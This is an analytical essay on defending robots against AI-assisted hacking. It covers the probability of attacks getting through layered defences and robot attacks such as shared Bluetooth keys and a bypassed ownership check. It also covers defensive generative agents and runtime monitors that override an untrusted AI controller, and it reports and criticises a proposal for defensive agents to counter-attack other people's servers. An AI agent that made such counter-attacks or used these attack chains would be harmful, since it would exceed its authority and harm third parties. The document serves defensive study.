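Suppose a robot has three layers of defence and an attacker gets past each in one try out of ten. If the layers are independent and one failed try ends the attack, the attacker succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. A fourth layer of the same strength would lower this to 1 in 10,000.

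In practice an attacker can often keep what they have gained. Someone who has obtained a Wi-Fi password still has it after failing to break into the operating system. If they can retry each layer separately, they need ten tries per layer on average, or 30 in total, and a fourth layer adds only ten more. In general, for *n* layers that each let through a share *p* of tries:

*starting again after every failure*: 1/*p*ⁿ attacks on average

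*keeping every gain*: *n*/*p* tries on average

Needing thirty tries can still be a serious obstacle for a person. At one day per try, a specialist would need six working weeks. An AI agent that needs ten minutes per try would finish in five hours, and several copies could work on different robots at once. Fast automated retries therefore remove most of the protection that came from the effort an attack required.

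Detection still protects against repeated attempts, because an attacker who tries more often also fails more often. Let *d* be the probability that a failed try sets off an alarm and leads to a response that ends the attack. The attacker then gets past one layer with probability *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*), and past three with the cube of that probability. The table uses *p* = 0.1. Its last column adds a 5% chance that a single flaw defeats all three layers without setting off an alarm.

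| Failed tries that end the attack | Attacker's success, independent layers | Attacker's success with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 33% | 36% |
| 1 in 5 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| All | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the familiar 1-in-1,000 figure holds only if every failed attempt ends the attack. Layers that block attempts without raising an alarm only delay a patient agent. If an alarm catches one failed attempt in five and somebody acts on it, the attacker's chance of success falls from certainty to less than 5%.

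Better alarms cannot reduce the risk from the shared flaw. Even when every failed try ends the attack, the overall risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5%, which is fifty times the risk with independent layers. Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly change the overall risk.

### Safeguards that fail together

Reliability engineers were studying such common-cause failures long before AI agents existed. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites rough estimates that when one component fails, a common cause disables the others in 7% to 40% of cases. His example is a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 18 times in 1,000 demands if failures were independent, but only five times given realistic common causes.

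Littlewood explains the problem with two emergency cooling pumps, either of which is sufficient. If each fails on one demand in ten, independently of the other, both fail together on one demand in a hundred. But suppose that one demand in ten comes in conditions so harsh that every pump of this type fails, and that the pumps always work otherwise. The second pump then adds nothing. If *p* is the failure probability under given conditions, and varies from one set of conditions to another, then:

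*probability that both fail* = (average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

The variance is zero only if conditions don't affect the chance of failure, so similar components nearly always fail together more often than independent ones. An attacker makes this worse by searching for the conditions in which every safeguard fails, whereas pumps meet harsh conditions by chance.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that extra layers can be useful against a deliberate attack, although they accept that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". Programs that separate teams wrote for the same task have tended to fail on the same inputs, and *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that experiments for NASA and the nuclear industry replicated this result. Yet combinations of such programs were still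 much more reliable on average than single ones.

Littlewood and Strigini advise making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. RIPS partly follows this advice, since it can detect a program that misuses access SROS2 has legitimately granted. But its rules identify programs by their SROS2 certificates, so an intruder who steals a certificate may deceive both. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on the underground experiments at the LHC particle accelerator, warns that "diversity should not be confused with independence." Two very different safeguards can still depend on the same computer, power supply or key.

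A fleet extends the problem from one robot to thousands. The model in *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) assumes that an attacker who finds a flaw in one type of component can usually compromise every component of that type. The attacker may need 30 tries to work out how to break into the first robot, but perhaps only three for each robot after that, one per layer. Makers can limit this by giving each device its own keys and by using what they learn from the first break-in to repair the other robots before the attacker reaches them.

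### Whether offensive AI makes layers insufficient

The March 2026 tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cannot support their conclusion that traditional layered defence is "insufficient against AI-powered offensive capabilities", because none of the three robots they tested had a layered defence. Each robot lacked basic authentication at an important point, and they themselves blame "an absence of security consideration during product development". To test the claim, researchers would have to let the AI agent attack a robot with working layers and record how far the agent got.

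The paper's proposed remedies also weaken its case. Several of the tasks it would give a defensive agent, such as turning on encryption, are ordinary security work that the makers could have done before selling the robots.

The little evidence from better-protected robots is mildly encouraging. Unitree's cloud for the G1 refused CAI's anonymous login, and the company's new ownership check stopped the attack on the G1 EDU in the form Laflamme had demonstrated. Neither case is a real test, because the researchers did not let CAI use the robot's certificates, and the ownership check does not stop an attacker who already has a robot's key.

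A better argument for the claim is that fixed rules cannot anticipate new chains of flaws. This is a serious objection to intrusion detection systems like RIPS, where an administrator must guess in advance what an attack will look like. It is a weaker objection to cryptographic signatures and access lists, which do not depend on recognising attacks. For example, a robot that accepts only signed updates rejects unsigned malicious updates even if nobody foresaw them.

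An attacker can combine steps that are each permitted. In the G1 EDU attack, Laflamme could use an ordinary account to get a genuine key from the real cloud service, and the robot correctly accepted it. The weakness was in how the checks worked together, which is easy to miss when different teams build the app, the cloud and the robot. An AI agent can try many such combinations with little effort from the attacker.

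AI also undermines the way designers decide how much protection to build. IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a zone must withstand. Level 2 covers attackers with simple methods and general skills, while level 3 covers those with sophisticated methods and specific knowledge of control systems. If an AI agent can supply that knowledge to an amateur, a robot designed for level 2 may face level 3 attacks. This is a reason to build stronger layers, and possibly more of them, but it does not show that layered defence has stopped working.

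The other good argument is that a company that leaves out a password is unlikely to build seven layers of protection. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, told the researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". This is a strong reason to expect that many consumer robots will remain badly protected.

But a maker with so little interest in security is just as unlikely to install a defensive agent. The objection is a better argument for defences that someone else can add, such as a gateway or monitoring system on a factory's own network, though few households could add these. The study also recommends that regulators require security in consumer robots, which could lead manufacturers to include the basic layers.

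### One discovery that could weaken several layers

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a possible common-cause failure that extends beyond any one fleet. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

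Per-device credentials, authenticated pairing, signed updates, secure boot and SROS2 all depend on cryptography. An attacker who could forge signatures might install hostile updates, get altered software past secure boot and connect their own programs to the middleware. Each check would accept the forgery as genuine, so none would raise an alarm. The same method would work on any manufacturer's robots that used the affected algorithm.

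In the statement, the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, takes this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. The statement followed what Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, call a week of conflicting warnings.

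The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so robot makers cannot tell from the statement whether their products are at risk. ROS 2 authenticates programs with elliptic-curve signatures, one of the older methods that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace, but the companies did not mention elliptic curves in the statement.

Both companies have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography by several years and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Robot makers will find this harder, because their machines can stay in service for a decade or more and some rarely receive updates. A maker must also send the new algorithm through the update channel while the robot can still trust the old signatures. Secure boot is even harder to change because its first check is fixed in the processor. If that processor supports only a broken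 algorithm, the maker has to replace the hardware.

New algorithms can have weaknesses of their own. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although no system in use was affected. A designer can require two signatures on every update, one from an established algorithm and one from a post-quantum standard, so that an attacker would have to break both. The robot runs the extra check only when it installs an update or starts up, so the check does not slow motor commands.

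## The case for defensive agents built on generative models

An alarm stops an attack only if somebody acts on it, and most robots have nobody on duty to respond. Households have no security staff, and a factory's specialists may be at home when an attack begins. Supporters of defensive agents would have an AI model monitor the robot continuously, check whether each alarm was real and respond before the attacker reached the motors.

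Mayoral-Vilches made the case most forcefully in his 2025 study of the Unitree G1. He wrote that a hacked humanoid can send thousands of probes, find flaws and launch attacks within seconds, while human analysts might not read the logs for hours or days. In his view, firewalls and access limits only slow such an attacker, and "the only viable defense" is an AI at least as capable as the attacker's.

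The case also depends on the assumption that attack and defence need much the same skills. A model that can find an open maintenance service can usually close it too. Mayoral-Vilches therefore expects defence to keep pace with attack as models improve.

How fast attackers move depends on the target. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an offensive agent reached all its targets on an undefended network of six computers in under 30 minutes. Few companies could find an intruder and agree on a response in that time. Harder targets take longer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked outside systems without human direction, and according to *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), they found and exploited unknown flaws over days to weeks. People can respond to an attack that lasts a week if they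 notice it. The argument from speed is strong for the consumer robots of March 2026, which were much easier targets.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), none of whom works for Alias Robotics, make an economic argument instead in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable or widespread systems because each new target took so much expert work. Cheap agents can try thousands of obscure systems, such as robots that sell in small numbers, and make a profit even if most attempts fail. Zhuo and colleagues do not assume that defenders can match attackers just by having equally good models, and they cite work suggesting that agents will help attackers more. They want defenders to train agents to attack in closed, audited test networks, then use the findings to build agents that can only defend.

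### A design for military vehicles

The idea of an autonomous defensive agent is older than today's generative models. From 2016 to 2019, a NATO research group with scientists from 11 countries designed an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA, for vehicles, ships, drones and weapons. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) explains that these machines often operate cut off from specialists, and that countermeasures must start at machine speed rather than the speed of human decisions. The enemy may jam the radio, or the crew may keep radio silence to avoid detection. Drones have no crew to fight malware, and the crews of other machines have neither the time nor the training to do it.

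Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, assume that malware has already reached at least one computer on the vehicle. They divide the agent's work into these functions:

| Function | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Collects network traffic, file changes and data on its own condition |
| Judging the state of the system | Compares the data with known patterns to find anomalies and risks |
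| Planning | Draws up possible responses and ranks them by cost, delay and risk |
| Acting | Carries out the chosen plan, checks its effects and adjusts it |
| Cooperating | Exchanges warnings and plans with other agents, a command centre or a person |
| Learning | Uses the results to improve all the other functions |

They illustrate the design with an invented attack on a parked vehicle. Malware enters the driving system from a maintenance computer and scans the network for the system that handles the crew's orders. An agent in the driving system notices the scan and warns the others. The malware then alters a settings file in the second system, where another agent sees that no maintenance was scheduled. A third agent, in the radio system, refuses all changes that lack special authorisation, so the malware cannot take over the radio. Finally, the agents disconnect their systems from the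 shared data cables and start recovery. That last step is acceptable on a parked vehicle but could be dangerous at speed.

To work like this, the agent needs access to every computer on the vehicle, including those inside sensors and motors. It also has to hide, because malware that finds it will try to destroy it. Commanders can observe and redirect it whenever they have a connection. The agent does not watch for abnormal physical behaviour, such as a vehicle that steers the wrong way; the design leaves that to other equipment.

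Kott and colleagues admit that the agent may "break" the computer it is defending. They accept this risk because in battle the alternative may be death or destruction. This reasoning is much weaker for a hospital robot or a robotic lawnmower, where the alternative to a risky repair is often a controlled stop.

In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019) expected that armed forces would take another 10 to 15 years to start using such agents daily. They list 12 unsolved problems, including certifying the agent and fitting it into its host's limited memory and computing power.

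### What generative models changed

The NATO agent needs a formal description of the vehicle, the threats to it and the likely effect of each response. The group left open whether engineers or the agent itself would produce this description. Other researchers trained defensive programs by trial and error in simulated networks. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, those programs chose from fixed lists of abstract actions, and their skills did not carry over to real systems.

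Because a generative model has learned from huge amounts of text and code, it can read the log of a program that nobody prepared it for, suggest what happened and write a command in response. The defensive agent in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* repeatedly checks system logs and network traffic for signs of attack, such as failed logins, scans or unauthorised programs. It then picks a response, such as adding a firewall rule, stopping a program, changing passwords, cutting off a computer or setting up a decoy.

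This agent started with a map of the network, administrator passwords and the monitoring tools, whereas the attacker had to discover the network step by step. This advantage is realistic, because defenders should know their own systems. A robot maker could similarly give its agent a list of every program that belongs on the robot and the topics each one uses.

Generative agents are less predictable, since the model can respond differently to the same alarm on different days. They are also slower than their supporters sometimes suggest. The response times Mayoral-Vilches published in 2026 are in seconds, although he wrote in 2025 that defensive AI can detect and respond to threats in milliseconds. A large model usually needs seconds to read the evidence and write an answer, so a robot still needs faster, simpler filters for its motor commands.

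### Learning a robot's normal behaviour

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues proposed three ways to defend robots with generative models. The least intrusive is to have a model learn a robot's normal behaviour and detect anything unusual, such as an odd Bluetooth connection.

To do this, the agent mostly needs to read network traffic, Bluetooth connections, system logs and middleware messages. Even reading these requires extensive privileges. On a robot with SROS2, the agent needs a certificate that lets it receive every topic it inspects, and an intruder who stole that certificate could read the same topics. Reading also uses computing power, as Soriano-Salvador and colleagues found when one stream of camera data slowed their whole robot.

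The method works only if no intruder is active while the model learns. A system that began learning during the unexplained 49-day connection to the lawnmower maker's server would have treated that connection as normal. The robot's behaviour must also be fairly regular. A mower that covers the same lawn and contacts the same server every day is easy to model, but a humanoid with new tasks each week and software that updates overnight will often do something harmless for the first time. Finally, the attack must look unusual. Laflamme's attack on the G1 EDU used a genuine key, so its early steps would have looked much like an owner connecting a new phone.

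Even a good detector is hard to use when attacks are rare. A monitor that checks a robot once a minute and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000 will produce about 526 false alarms a year. If the robot is attacked once that year, fewer than one alarm in 500 is real, and the owner will soon ignore them all.

A generative model could help by examining each alarm in context, for example by checking whether the maintenance log explains a new connection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give the example of telling a legitimate update from a malicious one, but a signature check makes that distinction faster and more reliably.

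### Writing and installing patches

Under the second proposal, the agent would write, test and install fixes on the robot while the robot kept working. The NATO group had excluded this task because its agent was meant to defeat malware, not to repair the software that the malware had exploited.

The examples from March 2026 are changes to settings: encrypting a connection, replacing a built-in password or closing a maintenance service. To make them, the agent needs access to the robot's configuration and administrator rights. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, agents took between 3 and 15 minutes to finish their first round of such changes on a small network. That is too slow against an attacker who is already inside, but fast enough if the agent starts when the owner first switches the robot on.

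Some of these changes depend on the system at the other end of the connection. A mower cannot replace the login it shares with every other mower unless the maker's server accepts the new one. If an agent changes the key that protects a robot's Bluetooth link, the owner's phone needs the new key too.

Other flaws require new code, and agents quickly got better at writing it. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed a best score of 22.3% on SEC-bench, a test of repairing security flaws. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey from August, describes PatchAgent, which locates the faulty code, writes a fix and runs the program's tests in one continuous loop. PatchAgent repaired more than 90% of 178 real flaws. The two tests differ, so the gap between the scores does not measure progress over those months. The survey also cites a finding that the strongest agents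 are notably better at patching than at exploiting, which favours defenders.

The review of LLM capability in vulnerability research reports that by November, agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. It rates patches from models that developers share only with selected partners as expert work, and patches from public models one level lower. Agents had also been checking their own patches since October 2025. On one set of real fixes, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases. This makes the judge useful for sorting candidate patches, but a robot that installed every patch the judge approved would sometimes install a bad one.

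Robots add difficulties because much of their software is firmware, the built-in code of small devices, and the owner or a security company often has only the compiled version. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that searched such firmware for flaws. One agent reported a Bluetooth encryption flaw that did not exist. An agent that tries to repair a non-existent flaw like this may break the Bluetooth connection for no benefit. The agents could not pinpoint real flaws until people told them how to validate their findings, and some of the material was too long for the model to process at once.

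A patch for a robot must also pass physical tests. Software tests can show that the patched program no longer crashes, but not that a humanoid still keeps its balance when a check added by the patch delays a message by a few milliseconds. The agent would need an accurate simulation, or it could wait until the robot was in its charger.

A robot that accepts only signed updates would also reject an unsigned patch from its own defensive agent. If the maker stored its signing key on the robot so that the agent could approve patches, an intruder who took over the agent could sign malicious software, perhaps for the whole fleet. It would be safer for the agent to send its patch to the maker, who would test and sign it. The robot would then have to rely on temporary measures, such as switching off the faulty service, until the signed version arrived. If the maker does not cooperate, as with Hypershell,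 nobody can sign the patch.

### Sharing warnings across a fleet

The third proposal is a network of agents that warn one another. If one mower detects a new attack, the others could block it before the attacker reaches them. Each agent needs its own alarms, reports from other robots, and permission to change its robot's settings in response to those reports.

The benefit of a warning depends on how the attack spreads. If an infected G1 looks for other robots within Bluetooth range, the infection moves from one machine to the next, so a warning sent over the internet can overtake it. An intruder in the mower maker's server could send a command to 267 mowers at once, leaving no time for a warning. If the warnings travel through that same server, the intruder can also suppress or forge them.

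False warnings are a serious risk, since a hacked robot could accuse healthy neighbours and get them disconnected. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a 2023 method in which robots build a shared blocklist from their accusations against one another. Its developers tested it only in simulated swarms. Companies would also have to agree on who runs such a network and what robots may report, because evidence of an attack can include maps of a home or camera images.

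### The Robot Immune System

Alias Robotics has been building towards these proposals with its Robot Immune System (RIS). CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes an early version as a hardware product modelled on the human immune system. RIS later became software that runs inside the robot. The company's product page lists an antivirus program, fixes for known flaws, encryption, intrusion prevention, an adaptive firewall and secure logs. On the controller of the UR3, a small industrial arm, RIS uses less than 80 megabytes of memory and under 5.6% of the processor, and adds at most 100 microseconds of delay.

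On its product page, the company says this version of the software adapts to its surroundings and evolves over time, but its March 2026 paper calls RIS "static" and rule-based. Both descriptions may be partly true, because a firewall can adjust its rules to traffic and still be unable to reason about an unfamiliar attack.

An EU-funded project then added generative models. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, mentions a CAI module, decoys that lure attackers into simulated robots, and central management for whole fleets. In the new version, small programs on each robot report to a platform where CAI is the "central intelligence". Alias Robotics says it has tried this version at two outside centres and in its own laboratory, on robot arms, warehouse vehicles, and the Unitree Go2 and G1. The tests included learning normal traffic and then injecting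 controlled threats.

Mayoral-Vilches illustrates the result with the Bluetooth attack that Makris and Finisterre found on the G1:

1. **Detect.** RIS notices an unexpected attempt to set up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth.
2. **Classify.** The agent recognises the message as an attempt to insert commands, made possible by keys that all G1 robots share.
3. **Block.** It replaces those keys, so the attacker can no longer send messages that the robot accepts.
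4. **Contain.** The attacker is left without administrator rights or remote control, and the robot keeps working.

On the Hookii mower, the agent closes the open maintenance service, isolates the connection to the maker's server and restores the boundary that keeps the mower on its lawn. The mower then halts safely, so the defence protects people but interrupts the mowing.

The paper gives times of under 8 seconds for the humanoid and under 12 for the mower, but calls them "illustrative". It also describes the 8 seconds as the time to contain the attack in one place and as the time only to detect it in another. The difference matters because an attacker with a prepared message may need only one try. A response after several seconds prevents that attack only if a fast filter holds the message while the model examines it.

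### Where the agent runs

A defensive agent can run on the robot, on a server in the same building or in the cloud. Each choice has a different weakness:

| Location | Delay | Computing power | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | Shortest | Little, shared with the robot's own programs | The agent keeps working |
| Local server | Short | Enough for a larger model | It survives an internet failure but not a local one |
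| Cloud | Longest and least predictable | Enough for the largest models | The robot loses the agent's help |

An agent on the robot can monitor Bluetooth connections and internal messages that never cross the building's network. But it drains the battery, and an intruder with administrator rights can switch it off. A separate device avoids both problems. Alias Robotics has built a prototype, RIS edge, for older robots that cannot run the software themselves. These robots make up more than a quarter of the market, according to CORDIS. A separate device protects only the connections that pass through it, however, so an attacker could bypass it over Bluetooth.

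Local servers also keep sensitive data in the building. For this purpose, Alias Robotics developed alias2-mini, a smaller model that customers can run on their own equipment. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, it protected two simpler networks as well as Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it performed poorly on a more complex one.

In the same experiments, thirty separate Claude agents, one on each computer, cost $63 for an hour of defence, while a single central agent with administrator access to all thirty computers cost $1.31. At those rates, a year of continuous work would cost about $18,000 per computer with separate agents and $380 with a central one. These figures are probably too high, because an agent would have less to do in quiet hours, but costs like these are why a designer might use a cheap filter and run the model only when something looks wrong. However, anyone who takes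 over the central agent controls every machine it protects. The NATO group described the same trade-off, noting that a network of equal agents has no single point of failure but is harder to coordinate.

Other companies split the defence between the robot and the cloud. VicOne's *Rthena runtime cyber-safety protection platform for deployed AI robots* describes an agent on each robot that monitors commands, sensors and the inputs to AI models. A cloud centre assesses whether an attack is changing the robot's behaviour and selects a response from those an approved policy permits. Customers can also use the cloud part alone, with data the robot already reports, or the on-board part alone where delays matter or there is no connection. The policy limits the damage from a wrong assessment, but it also brings back some of the fixed rules that generative agents were supposed to replace, because somebody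 must decide in advance which actions to permit.

### Counter-attacks

In his 2025 study, Mayoral-Vilches also wanted defensive agents to counterattack. Besides isolating hacked robots and feeding attackers false information, they could launch "counter-offensive operations to neutralize threats". He suggested that owners who discover unauthorised data collection could send false data to the manufacturer's servers, or use flaws in those servers as leverage to make the manufacturer stop.

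This goes further than NATO's design for the battlefield. Kott and colleagues let their agent delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, and only under rules of engagement. They had good reason to be strict, because attackers often work through other people's machines. If a hacked mower attacks a neighbour's robot, a counter-attack would hit a machine whose owner is also a victim, and in many countries it would probably be a crime. An agent can block the mower's messages without entering anybody else's computer. The three proposals of March 2026 do not include counter-attacks.

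## The case for limiting what a hacked robot can physically do

Layered defences and defensive agents try to keep intruders from controlling a robot's software. Some safety engineers assume that this will sometimes fail, and ask what the robot could then do to a person standing next to it. They want the robot to be slowed or stopped by parts that an intruder cannot reach over a network. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls this decoupling safety from security, meaning that the machine must stay safe even if an attacker has administrator rights on its computer.

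Limiting what a robot can physically do does not depend on recognising the attack. A speed limiter treats a malicious command, a software bug and an AI planner's mistake in the same way, so an offensive AI agent gains nothing by finding a new chain of flaws through which to send the command. Inertia also helps the defender, because even an intruder in full control of a heavy machine cannot change its speed instantly and so needs some time to cause harm.

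### Stops and limits outside the main computer

The simplest protection is a hard-wired emergency stop, which contains no software. A current runs through its button to a relay that connects the motors to their power supply. Pressing the button or cutting the wire breaks the circuit, so the relay opens and the brakes engage. An intruder cannot send the circuit commands because it has no means of receiving them. The Vision 60's emergency stop, by contrast, accepts commands over Wi-Fi, which makes it part of the attack surface.

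Speed limits need some electronics. A safety-rated limiter typically measures the speed of each joint or wheel through two separate channels, and cuts the motor's power if either reading is too high or the two disagree. The limiter protects against an intruder only if the limit is stored outside the main computer. Many robots also have ordinary software speed settings, which anyone with administrator rights can change.

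Speed matters because the energy of a blow rises with the square of the speed. An arm with ten kilograms of moving mass carries 5 joules at one metre per second, but only about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. Force limits address the other common injury, in which the robot presses someone against a wall or table. A limiter can measure the force from the motor current or a joint sensor, and a slipping clutch can cap it without measurement.

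In the classic design that NIST describes, a separate safety controller combines such functions in its own small computer. Tethers and mechanical stops are simpler. A tether would catch the window-cleaning robot if an intruder switched off its suction. A mechanical stop can prevent an exoskeleton's joint from bending too far, although it would not stop the joint from pushing at the wrong moment on a staircase.

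### A simple controller behind a complex one

Cutting the power does not make a humanoid safe if it would then fall over. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, gives the machine a second controller instead. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, explains that the combined system has the safety of one controller and the features of the other.

The complex controller does the robot's normal work and may contain an AI model. Engineers do not have to trust it. The safety controller can do much less, perhaps only brake or stand still, but it is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively or prove correct. A runtime monitor selects which controller commands the motors.

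In each control cycle, the monitor reads the sensors and computes where the complex controller's next command could take the robot. If the safety controller could still bring the robot to safety from there, the monitor lets the command through. If not, it gives control to the safety controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a step in which the monitor returns control to the complex controller once the robot is safe and stable.

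The monitor therefore needs to know which states the robot can still be rescued from. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states are a smaller set:

*R* = all admissible states from which the safety controller, if it takes over now, can keep every later state admissible

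A robot that is ten centimetres from a wall and moving towards it at two metres per second has not hit anything, so its state is admissible. The state is not recoverable, because the robot's brakes cannot stop it in time. The monitor has to switch while the state is still inside *R*. Designers often shrink *R* by the furthest the state could move in one time step, and have the monitor switch as soon as the state leaves this smaller set.

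For some machines, engineers can calculate part of *R* in advance. Abdi and colleagues approximate the machine with linear equations and look for a quantity that always falls while the safety controller is in charge, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If that quantity starts below a certain level, it stays below it. This calculation is much harder for walking robots. The safe-stoppability test of Sun and colleagues gives a probability that the robot will stop without falling, which is weaker than a guarantee.

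Overestimating *R*, the set of states from which the robot can recover, allows the robot into unrecoverable states, while underestimating *R* interrupts harmless work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the estimate of *R* as the main constraint on safe switching. Some designs check commands while the machine runs and use a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation takes too long. The aircraft ground-collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also uses a stored manoeuvre, which rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

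Sha's design was meant to handle faulty software, and the first versions ran all three parts on one computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes the monitor or the safety controller. An intruder with administrator rights could also switch them off.

In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) therefore put both on a separate chip. Their example was Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from operators. In one case it drove a motor at 1,410, then 2, then 1,604 hertz, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210. An independent monitor that enforced the range would have overridden all three commands. Injected code takes time to run, so their own monitor also timed the control program and could detect a change of 0.6 microseconds. They built it for an inverted pendulum, a standard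 balancing test, and assumed that nobody updates the system remotely, which is not true of many robots.

### Braking before a wall

A robot driving straight at a wall shows how the monitor sets its limit. The robot's state consists of its distance from the wall, *d*, and its speed, *v*. If the brakes reduce the speed by *a* metres per second every second, the state is recoverable as long as:

*d* > *v*² / 2*a*

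With *v* = 1.5 and *a* = 1.5, the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop. But the monitor cannot wait until that point, because it takes time to read the sensors and apply the brakes. During this delay, *t*, an intruder may also accelerate the robot at its maximum rate, *b*. The monitor must therefore brake when:

*d* ≤ *vt* + ½*bt*² + (*v* + *bt*)² / 2*a*

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers during the delay, and the last is the braking distance from its new, higher speed. The table uses a delay of 0.2 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

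| Speed when the monitor reads the sensors | Braking distance alone | With delay, steady speed | With delay, intruder accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.18 m | 0.28 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.33 m | 0.53 m | 0.70 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.05 m | 1.28 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.33 m | 1.73 m | 2.03 m |

In the TIAGo test, the intrusion detector RIPS took an average of 0.83 seconds to react. At 1.5 metres per second, that delay would increase a robot's stopping distance to about two metres, even if the robot did not accelerate. A defensive agent that needs eight seconds is far too slow for this job.

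The result holds only if the robot brakes as well as assumed. On a wet floor or with a heavy load, *a* may fall by half, and a robot that starts braking at 1.28 metres will then hit the wall. An intruder can wait for these conditions, so the designer has to use the worst-case value of *a*, not the average.

A robot needs more distance to stop for a person walking towards it than for a wall. If the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the monitor in the last column must react at about 3.4 metres rather than 1.28. Few rooms in a home have that much space. If the robot moves at 0.3 metres per second, one metre is enough, so a robot that relies on braking alone has to move slowly when it shares a room with people.

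### Restarting before an intruder can do harm

Abdi and colleagues found a way to protect a machine with one ordinary computer and a separate timer. Restarting the computer from a clean copy of its software removes an intruder, at least for a moment. If the restarts come often enough, the intruder never has time to push the machine into a dangerous state. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The timer resets the computer, which loads its software from read-only memory.
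2. The computer keeps all outside connections closed while a safety controller steadies the machine.
3. It calculates how long the machine would stay safe if an intruder took over immediately.
4. It sets the timer for the next restart. The timer accepts one setting per cycle, so an intruder cannot postpone the restart.
5. The connections open, and the normal controller works until the timer runs out.

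Let *δ* be the time until the next restart, *r* the time the restart takes, and *s* the time the safety controller then needs to bring the machine back into *R*. The interval *δ* is safe if three conditions hold:

- Whatever the intruder commands, the machine stays in admissible states for the whole of *δ* + *r*.
- From any state the intruder could have reached by then, the safety controller keeps the machine admissible for a further time *s*.
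- At the end of *s*, the machine is in a recoverable state.

The connections stay closed and the safety controller keeps working until an interval meets these conditions. The restart counts as time under the intruder's control because the motors keep executing the last command they received.

If the robot from the braking example starts three metres from the wall, an intruder can accelerate it at full power for about 1.9 seconds before it is too late to brake. If the computer restarts in 0.39 seconds, as in the team's helicopter tests, *δ* can be up to 1.5 seconds. If the restart takes ten seconds, as the team assumed for a controller with Linux, no value of *δ* is safe, and the robot would need a separate brake that engages during every restart.

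Tests of the method used a laboratory helicopter fixed to a stand and a simulated warehouse heating system. The longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds for the helicopter and about 1 hour 44 minutes for the warehouse. The normal controller was available an estimated 64.3% of the time on the helicopter and 99.9% in the warehouse.

The researchers then acted as intruders. They stopped the helicopter's control program, gave it false readings and, in the hardest test, turned off the fans as soon as the connections opened after each restart. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but in the hardest test it made no progress along its path. The method protected people and property, but an attacker could still keep the helicopter from doing its job. A walking robot would be harder to protect this way, because the G1's balance program normally runs about 20 times in 0.39 seconds.

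Restarts do not repair the flaw that let the intruder in. Abdi and colleagues shuffle the order of tasks and the layout of memory so that the same attack is harder to repeat, but an offensive agent can keep trying at little cost. This does not matter if every interval meets the three conditions. It matters a great deal if the owner simply restarts the robot on a fixed schedule. If an intruder causes damage within one interval with probability *p*, the risk after *k* intervals is:

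1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a robot restarts every hour and the chance *p* of a successful attack between restarts is 1%, the chance of at least one successful attack in a day is about 21%. With a ready-made attack that works in seconds, *p* is close to 1 and the restarts hardly help.

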